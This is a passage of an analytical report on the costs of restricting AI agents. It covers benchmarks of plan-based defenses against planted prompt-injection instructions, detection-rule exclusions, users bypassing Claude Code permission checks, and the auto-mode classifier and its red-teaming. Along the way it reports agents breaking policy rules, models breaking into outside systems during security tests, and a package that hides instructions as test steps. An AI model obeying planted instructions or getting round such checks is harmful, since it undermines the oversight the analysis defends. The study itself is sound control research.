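How much usefulness this restriction loses depends on how many tasks an agent can plan in advance. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, contains many simple requests such as paying a bill, for which the agent reads a file and then sends the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to make a new plan midway, so they wrote 60 tasks that all do. In one type, a shop interrupts the checkout to ask for a code it has just emailed to the customer.

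They tested 12 models on these tasks under several restrictions. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a checker can approve changes to it. Progent updates its rules about which tools the agent may use as the work goes on. The table gives the share of tasks that six of the models completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Model | Unrestricted | CaMeL | DRIFT | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
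| Qwen3 235B | 23.3% | 0% | 36.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 28.3% | 16.7% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models, so the loss in usefulness equaled the unrestricted agent's full score, which was 10 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a restriction makes every task impossible, this loss necessarily grows as agents become more capable.

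The zeros probably exaggerate how much usefulness a good procedure would lose. *AutoDojo* (2026) did not test CaMeL on these tasks because the design needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. A written procedure can also draw on experience that a plan made from scratch lacks. Someone who had used the shop before would know to include a step for the emailed code.

DRIFT is better evidence because it allows some replanning. The three weakest models did better with it, some only slightly, while the other eight for which Li and colleagues report results lost between 12 and 60 points. The loss grew from 23 points with GPT-4o to 60 with GPT-5.1, and from 27 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 43 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.1 completed only one task with DRIFT, which may mean that the two work badly together for reasons unrelated to the model's capability. Under Progent, the loss was 47 points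 with both GPT models and rose from 47 to 55 with the two Claude models.

The loss also depends heavily on the type of task. With GPT-4o mini, DRIFT lowered completion on Li and colleagues' tasks from 46.7% to 18.3%, a loss of 28 points. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran DRIFT with the same model on AgentDojo, where it lowered completion from 70.1% to 59.8%, a loss of 10 points. Their own design, which checks each action that would affect the outside world and leaves the plan to the agent, completed 60.8%, one task more than DRIFT. So on tasks that an agent can plan in advance, limiting the agent's effects lowered completion about as much as restricting its plan.

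### Why the cost can also fall

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the opposite trend when they extended CaMeL to teams of agents. They tested the extension with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo and one other benchmark. The loss of usefulness tended to fall as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. They suggest that capable models cope better with the restriction. For instance, a better model may write a program that covers more of the cases that could arise.

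Both trends can be real. Let u be the share of tasks that need a step missing from the plan, and F the share of tasks that an unrestricted agent completes. Let g be the completion rate lost on the remaining tasks because the agent plans them badly. If the unrestricted agent does equally well on both kinds of task, the restriction lowers overall completion by

u·F + (1 − u)·g.

As models improve, unrestricted agents succeed on more of the tasks that need an unplanned step (F), and restriction lowers the success rate on other tasks by less (g). Suppose F rises from 50% to 90% and g falls from 15 percentage points to 3. If 6% of tasks need an unplanned step, as in AgentDojo, the overall loss in success rate from restriction falls from 17 points to 8. If half of tasks need one, the loss rises from 33 points to 47.

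The share u will probably rise too, because companies give stronger agents longer tasks. If each step has an independent 2% chance of requiring something unplanned, about 6% of three-step tasks and 64% of 50-step tasks will need a new plan. An upgrade can therefore reduce the loss on a company's existing work but increase it on the new work the company then assigns.

### Guidance after a block

Some of the lost usefulness comes from how a control responds to a bad step. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tells an agent how to continue after a block. A model first turns the organisation's written policy into formal rules, and people check and complete them. The agent then writes a plan, and a verification program checks that each tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a rule. If the plan fails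 a check, the agent can revise it up to eight times.

A monitor checks every call the agent makes before it runs. Suppose an airline's agent tries to cancel a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The monitor blocks the cancellation, and the agent sees the reason and the steps left in its plan. It can then run the missing check and, if the passenger hasn't flown, cancel the booking.

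He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. On average, SOTERIA had 1.7 times the success rate of the best alternative. It recorded no violations, but this follows from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the rules used for scoring. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, were:

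| Type of work | Unrestricted, all completed tasks | Unrestricted, no rule broken | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA completed more of the airline and retail tasks than the unrestricted agent, even when the unrestricted agent wasn't penalized for breaking rules. The gain was larger for Opus 4.6 than for the three weaker models, so on these tasks the restriction made agents more useful, and this benefit grew with capability.

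Blocking alone did not have this effect. On the retail tasks, three other guards lowered Opus 4.6's completion rate from 53.5% to between 35% and 45%. Planning explains part of the difference. GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% of the airline tasks when unrestricted, 54% when it first wrote a plan but was not forced to follow it, and 60% with the full SOTERIA system. A company could get the first six-point gain by asking its agent to plan, without restricting it.

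The results on file and terminal tasks are less favourable. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without restrictions but 8 with SOTERIA, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 7 to 4. The other two models did not lose any. Whether the restriction was worthwhile for Opus 4.6 depends on how much the broken rules mattered. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and a company might not mind if an agent skipped that step but still got the file right.

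The rules also fit these tests unusually well, because He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results. Writing them took a few hours for each type of work. A company whose policies change every month would have to keep revising them.

Other systems distinguish actions that need a correction from those that must never run. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into "ready", "waiting" and "forbidden". A waiting action becomes ready once the agent meets a missing condition, such as entering the code the shop emailed.

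Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard that directs an agent to proceed, refuse or revise its plan, and gives its reasons. In one test, harmful instructions appeared partway through harmless tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 81% of the harmless tasks with this guard, but only 10% with an earlier one that mainly offered a generic hint to try something safer. GPT-5.1 already completed 70% with no guard, so it gained little from the new one, reaching 73%.

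### Checking rules or requiring a procedure

In its usual mode, SOTERIA lets the agent depart from its own plan as long as it breaks no rule, so the agent doesn't need a known procedure. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another. The cancellation plan doesn't include the lookup, but the monitor allows it because the lookup only reads data. SOTERIA also has a strict mode, which permits only the plan's own steps and would block the lookup. The success rates come from the version with the rule monitor, which strict mode doesn't use, so they are not evidence for holding an agent to a fixed sequence.

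Still, many of the rules restrict more than effects. The one about cancellations can be written as

for every Cancel(x), there is an earlier NotFlown(x) that returned "true".

This rule is a small piece of a procedure. It prescribes one step and its place in the order, because skipping that step could cause a wrongful cancellation, but it leaves the rest of the method open. An agent can still use a novel solution that satisfies all the rules. Claude Opus 4.5's way around the airline's rule on changing flights would presumably have been allowed too, unless somebody had written a rule against it.

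For the data job, a company could require a fresh backup before any change to a shared table and a test run after any change to the configuration. The agent could then correct the line, even though the restart-and-restore procedure doesn't include that fix.

### Whether stronger models break more rules

The case for loosening restrictions on better models assumes that their deviations do less harm. He and colleagues recorded how often unrestricted agents broke at least one rule:

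| Model | Airline | Retail | Files, documents and terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 10% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 12% | 44% |

Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks in every column, but it broke rules clearly less often than the others only on the airline tasks. An agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule, which may make the weaker models look more careful than they are. The tasks were also ordinary ones, with no special pressure to succeed, and the count doesn't distinguish trivial breaches from serious ones.

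*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing pressure, though with much older models. Its agents repeatedly revised their work to score better on a goal. In simulated tool tasks, unsafe behaviour fell from 32% with GPT-3.5 to 22% with GPT-4. But when the agents rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets became more toxic in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5 and 76% with GPT-4.

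There is better evidence that newer models are harder to mislead. The restrictions that Li and colleagues tested are mainly meant to stop agents from obeying instructions that outsiders have planted in the material they work with. Without restrictions, GPT-4o carried out such instructions in 38% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 5%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so in 12% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1%. A restriction that prevents only this harm therefore has less of it to prevent in newer models. However, Li and colleagues caution that newer models have probably been trained on the kind of planted text used in the tests, so the improvement may be smaller against unfamiliar text.

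None of these tests measures how much damage each breach would do. In the British security tests, a weaker model might have tried the same things as Claude Mythos 5 but failed to get into anyone's systems. Companies also tend to give capable agents wider access and harder work, and people already take part in a smaller share of an agent's actions on complex tasks than on simple ones. A stronger model may therefore deviate in harmful ways less often but do more damage each time.

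### When the net cost rises, stays level or falls

Suppose an agent would deviate on 10% of its tasks, and each good deviation gains $20. The first row below describes the company's current model, and the others describe possible results of an upgrade. A negative net cost means the restriction saves money.

| Situation | Harmful share (s) | Gain (b) | Loss (L) | Net cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
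| Current model | 1% | $20 | $4,000 | −$2.02 |
| Better judgement | 0.2% | $20 | $4,000 | $1.20 |
| Better judgement and wider access | 0.2% | $20 | $12,000 | −$0.40 |
| Better judgement and better results within the procedure | 0.2% | $5 | $4,000 | −$0.30 |

The net cost rises when the new model makes fewer harmful deviations, the possible damage stays the same, and the procedure leaves out steps that the work often needs. Long repairs and purchases with unexpected steps fit this description, particularly if a blocked agent gets no guidance. In the example, an unchanged restriction that was worth having before the upgrade wastes money after it.

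The usefulness cost stays roughly level if harmful deviations become less common but proportionally more damaging. If the harmful share of deviations halves while wider access doubles the damage from each harmful one, the expected harm is unchanged. The restriction is then worth about as much as before, provided that the gain from a good deviation hasn't changed either.

The usefulness cost falls when the model improves mainly within the procedure, as it may on short tasks that an agent can plan in advance. It also falls when the possible damage grows faster than the agent's judgement improves. A company can lower the cost by replacing a fixed sequence with rules about the few steps that matter, and by telling a blocked agent which of those steps it missed.

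## Whether restrictions hold or are quietly relaxed

A company can work out how strict a control should be and still end up with a looser one, because people who work with the control every day tend to add exceptions. Each exception may be sensible when it is added, but few people later check whether it still is. The best long-term record of this comes from security teams' rules for detecting attacks.

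### How analysts silence a noisy rule

A detection rule is a pattern that software checks against every new log record, raising an alert when a record matches. If a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst can add an *exclusion*, which stops the rule from alerting in specified circumstances.

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran trace the history of one Windows rule. The rule raises an alert when a program loads a library used for shadow copies, the snapshots Windows keeps of its files. Ransomware typically interferes with these snapshots just before it encrypts a computer, but backup software works with them every day.

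For the first fifteen months, each exclusion named one harmless program. Then, on 31 October 2022, the maintainers excluded three whole folders, including the two where most Windows applications are installed. An attacker needs elevated rights to write to those folders, but with them can put any program there without triggering the rule. The maintainers knew this and left a comment telling users to replace the folder with the exact applications they use. Three and a half years later, the exclusion was still in the public rule and in unedited copies of it.

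By April 2026, 27 exclusions had been added to the rule. Of these, 24 were still in force, and the maintainers had replaced the other three with slightly different versions.

### Nine years of exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules to which practitioners from many organisations contribute. They examined nine years of history, including 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's detection logic. For each revision they compared three counts before and after: the exclusion conditions (E), the values listed inside those conditions (V), and the conditions that define what the rule looks for (S). A revision added an exclusion if

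(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0), and ΔS ≤ 0.

The test on V detects when an analyst adds a program to an existing list. These changes made up 31% of the additions, and a comparison of structure alone would miss them because they leave the rule's structure unchanged. The test on S leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new activity and add an exclusion to make the extension usable.

By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. More than half of the additions (56%) came after a rule's first year, so the growth wasn't just early tuning.

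Many of the exclusions were too recent to have a three-year record, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics. Each time someone removes d of the n exclusions still under observation, the estimated share that survives is multiplied by (1 − d/n). The share surviving to time t is the product of these factors:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for all removals up to time t.

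An estimated 89.9% of the exclusions were still in place after one year and 86.7% after three. Fewer than 4% of those that lasted a year disappeared over the next two.

Maintainers did not seem to give more attention to exclusions on a rule that was the only one in the collection covering a type of attack, although these exclusions were riskier. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some overlap. With only 8 removals among the 71, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%, so a moderate difference between the groups cannot be ruled out.

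### Why nobody removes them

An analyst whose rule keeps flagging a harmless program has few good alternatives to an exclusion. The analyst rarely has the authority to remove the program from the company's computers. Rewriting the rule takes time and may be impossible if the log doesn't contain whatever distinguishes the harmless case. Lowering the alert's severity leaves the number of alerts the same, and deleting the rule gives up its protection. An exclusion stops the unwanted alerts and can take only one line to write.

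To remove an exclusion, someone has to find out why it is there, whether the reason still holds, and whether anything now depends on it, and no one has that job. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest that exclusions hide the need for their own review, because alerts prompt analysts to look at a rule and an exclusion prevents those alerts. They did not measure this, but offer it as an explanation that fits the data. The timing of removals does fit it, since 52% came within six months and 76% within a year, when somebody probably still remembered the change.

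Deviation-based control for agents has the same asymmetry. If a detector flags every edit to a configuration file, the engineer who keeps dismissing those alarms has a reason to exclude the edits from detection. A year later, the agent may edit the file to redirect a job's output into a table that other teams share, and with no alarm, people may not remember that the exclusion exists.

### What the study can't establish

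SigmaHQ is a public collection of rules whose maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, whereas a working SOC adjusts its rules to one network. A company that knows its own systems might remove more exclusions, or it might add far more and remove none. The findings apply most directly to organisations that use the public rules nearly unchanged.

The counts are also approximate. One person checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and could not decide on 27. The test had marked 58 of the rest as additions, and the checker confirmed 48 of them. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions are real. The test can also record a withdrawal when a rule has changed to ignore more, for example when a maintainer replaces two named programs with a whole folder.

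A lasting exclusion may also be correct. If a backup program was harmless in 2021 and is still harmless in 2026, there is no reason to remove its exclusion. The study can identify exclusions that an attacker could easily exploit, but not which exclusions are wrong. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64% would apply to a program without special rights if the attacker gave it the right file name. Maintainers sometimes fix this. One replaced five exclusions for bare names such as chrome.exe with three that give the program's full location.

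An earlier study, Long and Evans's *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), describes the same rules quite differently. It followed 6,859 rules from SigmaHQ and from a collection maintained by the software company Splunk. About 56% had at least one change to their detection logic. Long and Evans used GPT-5 to infer the purpose of each change and found that between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between catching more and reducing false positives. Of the 503 rules that reversed direction at least twice, 319 had not settled by April 2026.

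One Splunk rule looks for attackers who create a new administrator account. Windows logs the creation of the account and its promotion to administrator as separate events. Some versions of the rule require both events, while others raise an alert if only one appears. The maintainers switched from the looser version to the stricter one and immediately switched back, then tried combining the two 13 months later.

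The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Of the SigmaHQ changes that Long and Evans classified, 41% mainly widened a rule's coverage and 30% mainly reduced false positives. A rule can therefore cover more kinds of attack each year while also excluding more programs. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's results show that exclusions accumulate, but not that the rules as a whole detect less than they used to.

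### What users of a coding agent had already allowed

Claude Code's users have been adding exceptions too. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter, which runs code in a language such as Python. These seem to be shares of all active users, in which case about 97% of those with a rule had written a very broad one.

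Permission to run Python is nearly as broad as permission to run anything, because a Python program can delete files and start other commands. On the data job, an engineer might allow Python so that the agent can search the error log without asking. The same rule would let the agent run a script that deletes the shared customer table.

About 62% of users had gone further, either switching off permission checks at some point or clicking "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks bypassed. Like an exclusion, "don't ask again" is available when the interruption is most annoying, but to withdraw the permission, users have to remember it and find the setting. Anthropic has not published how often users withdraw permissions, so there is no ratio to compare with the 5.4 to 1 for detection rules.

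Not all of these users were careless. Someone who runs the agent on a disposable machine with no valuable data can reasonably turn off every prompt, because this setup limits the damage the agent can do. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish these users from people who turned off every prompt on their work laptops.

Some companies looked for a compromise before Anthropic offered one. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who built a tool that sent each pending action to a small AI model. The model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and passed anything sensitive to a person through the company's chat system. At Garner Health, staff maintained lists of approved commands by hand, but the agent's chained commands were still rejected.

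### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal setting in about five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview that Team plan customers could turn on. The company still recommended using it in isolated environments. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that a new version had made it the default more widely by late September. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and editor sessions on every plan. On 22 October the company said that it would become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

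People who had already chosen another default could keep it, although Claude Code might prompt them once to switch. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest permission rules but doesn't delete them. If someone who once allowed all Python programs goes back to Manual mode, those programs can again run without approval.

### A better control, or a more convenient one?

On a favourable reading, Anthropic replaced a control that was failing. Users approved 93% of prompts according to its March figures and 97% according to its August figures. In its study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

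The settings data strengthen this reading. Suppose that a quarter of sessions have no checks and that users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest. Users would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands, and fewer if their own rules let some through without a prompt. If the sessions without checks stayed that way and the rest moved to auto mode, the share stopped would rise to about 67%. Auto mode would also be a tighter control for anyone who switched to it from no checks.

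Critics can reply that Anthropic dropped human approval because it was inconvenient. In March the company said auto mode was for people who were skipping checks, and for tasks where approving each action wasn't worth the small gain in safety. By August it was the default for careful reviewers too, unless they had chosen otherwise. Anthropic also promoted the change as a way to get more work done. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any action safer.

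Anthropic's study compared the classifier only with existing prompts. It did not test prompts that appear rarely and only for serious actions, which might have kept reviewers' attention.

The two readings overlap, because the inconvenience was probably a large part of why human approval failed. People who face dozens of prompts a day stop reading them or write a rule that suppresses them. The evidence suggests that auto mode is a better control for the average user, but it is weaker for people who read each prompt. It is reassuring that the classifier blocked nearly all the commands that testers refused, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so refusing it doesn't show that they review prompts carefully.

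The maker of an automated control can test and repair it, while nobody has a similar fix for a reviewer's fatigue. Anthropic gave the safety company Apollo Research two weeks to attack the classifier, then strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set it had withheld. But Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary steps for running a project's tests, and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

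### The 25% rise in code submissions

Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. If auto mode caused the difference, prompts were preventing a good deal of work. But the figure compares users who chose auto mode with those who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, if the first group already submitted 20 pull requests a month and the second submitted 16, the difference would be 25% even if auto mode had no effect.

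The model is another possible cause. Auto mode doesn't support older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, so its users will tend to use newer ones, which may be more productive in any mode. The number of pull requests is also a weak measure of their value, because an agent that splits its work into smaller pieces will submit more of them.

The staggered launch offers a better comparison. Team customers got the new default on 14 August, while Enterprise customers had to opt in for some weeks longer. Anthropic could measure how much submissions changed in each group over those weeks, counting everyone, not only the people who used auto mode. A larger rise among Team customers would be fairly good evidence that auto mode was responsible, if the two groups had followed similar trends before then.

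### Why people depart from procedures

Accident researchers have long known that workers depart from written procedures, but they disagree about what this means. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Sidney Dekker contrasts two views. One view is that a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. The other is that a procedure is a resource, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to apply it.

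Dekker argues that workers are often in a double bind. When something goes wrong, they can be blamed for being inflexible if they followed a procedure that didn't fit the situation, or for breaking the rules if they adapted it. An engineer who has to approve every command is in a similar position. Reading each prompt properly delays work that the company wants finished, but a broad permission rule will look reckless if the agent deletes a table. Dekker recommends finding out why practice differs from the procedure instead of simply pressing people to comply.

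Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research on workplace safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) and found a similar division. Some researchers treat rules as fixed limits that experts impose on workers, and violations as bad behaviour. The rest treat rules as something skilled workers constantly adapt to local conditions. Hale and Borys propose combining the two views by making the monitoring and revision of rules central to managing them. Workers would regularly and openly discuss with their supervisors which rules no longer fit.

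SigmaHQ follows half of this process for its detection rules. Maintainers quickly add an exception when a rule causes trouble, but nothing prompts them to reconsider the exception later. Anthropic's use of its settings data comes closer to what Hale and Borys recommend. The company measured how far users had departed from the official control, took this as evidence that the control didn't work, and changed it publicly.

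Dekker, Hale and Borys are fairly sympathetic to people who adapt rules, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how adaptation can end in disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and seven astronauts died. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for such damage, but the shuttles had come back safely, and the engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

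Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. The formula for runs of harmless cases shows that, if every flight had carried the same risk, this record would still have been compatible with an almost 12% chance of disaster per flight. Sessions with checks bypassed can mislead users in the same way, because hundreds may pass without harm before one goes badly wrong. Willison had this history in mind when he predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026.

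Vaughan also found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They documented the damage, discussed it in formal reviews, and approved each flight. An organisation can therefore relax its standards even when everyone responsible for upholding them can see each decision.

### Where strict rules have lasted

Some strict procedures have survived for decades. Railways use interlocking, which links signals and track switches so that a signaller can't send two trains onto conflicting routes. An 1889 law let the British government require it on passenger lines, and railways still use it, now often in electronic form. It has probably lasted because a machine enforces it and it barely hinders ordinary work. Signallers have little reason to want an exception, since no legitimate task requires conflicting routes. Interlocking is also closer to an effect limit than to a fixed procedure,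 because it rules out dangerous combinations but lets the signaller decide which train goes first.

Rules that depend on people's cooperation are less likely to hold. Since 1981, US regulations have barred airline crews from non-essential activities, including casual conversation, during taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. The rule is easy to remember, has an obvious purpose and applies for only a short part of most flights. But the pilots of a Colgan Air flight that crashed near Buffalo in 2009 broke the rule by chatting during the approach, and US investigators listed this among the contributing causes.

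Among coding agents, the clearest exception to the new default is for health data. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, unless someone has chosen another mode. Legal liability is the likely reason. But auto mode and the mode without checks remain available at these organisations.

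Users have also kept strict rules for a few kinds of action. At Nuro, engineers block recursive deletion outright. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Unlike the requirement to approve every shell command, these restrictions are narrow, so they seldom get in the way, and the people they inconvenience can see what they are for.

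Incidents can make restrictions tighter again. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic made changes that included real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*. It is too early to know whether these measures will last once the incidents are no longer recent.

### How to recognise each kind of relaxation

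A control can become looser in three ways, and each leaves different evidence:

| How the control loosens | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Open revision | Someone with authority changes the official rule | A dated decision with a named owner and a stated reason |
| Local exceptions | The official rule stays the same, but people add permissions around it | A growing number of exclusions or permission rules in individual files |
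| Silent neglect | The rule and its exceptions stay the same, but the control stops working or people stop paying attention to it | The control fails to stop a harmful action that someone plants as a test |

Auto mode's change to default and the increase in access Anthropic gives its own agents were both open revisions. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic wrote that twelve months earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now "routine". Outsiders can dispute such decisions because they know about them, but openness doesn't make the decisions right, as NASA's formal reviews showed. A better sign that a change is justified is whether the organisation said in advance what evidence would justify it, as Utah did for its prescribing pilots.

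Users' broad permission rules are local exceptions to official policy. Officially, Claude Code still asked before running most shell commands, but for about half of command-line users it no longer did. A company can detect this by counting the exceptions in its staff's settings. If the count rises, people may be careless or the official rule may not fit their work, so the company should ask them why they added the exceptions before deleting any.

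Silent neglect is harder to find because it may leave nothing to count. A company has to test its reviewers with a planted command, as Anthropic did, and test its automated controls in a similar way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. This was neglect if nobody knew, or a local exception if someone had decided that the filters weren't needed for that work. Either way, a harmless test message that the filters should have blocked would have revealed the gap on the first day.

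Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, and the same could work for an agent's permissions. An exception would then lapse unless someone renewed it, instead of staying until someone made the effort to remove it. The returning prompts or alerts would remind people to renew the exception if they still wanted it.

An engineer who had to renew fifty permissions in one afternoon could also start renewing them without thinking. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore recommend reviewing the riskiest exclusions first, those that cover a lot and that an attacker could use without special rights. In SigmaHQ, 657 of the 5,336 file names and locations in the exclusions fit that description. For a coding agent, this would mean reviewing permission to run any Python program first and permission to run a code formatter last.
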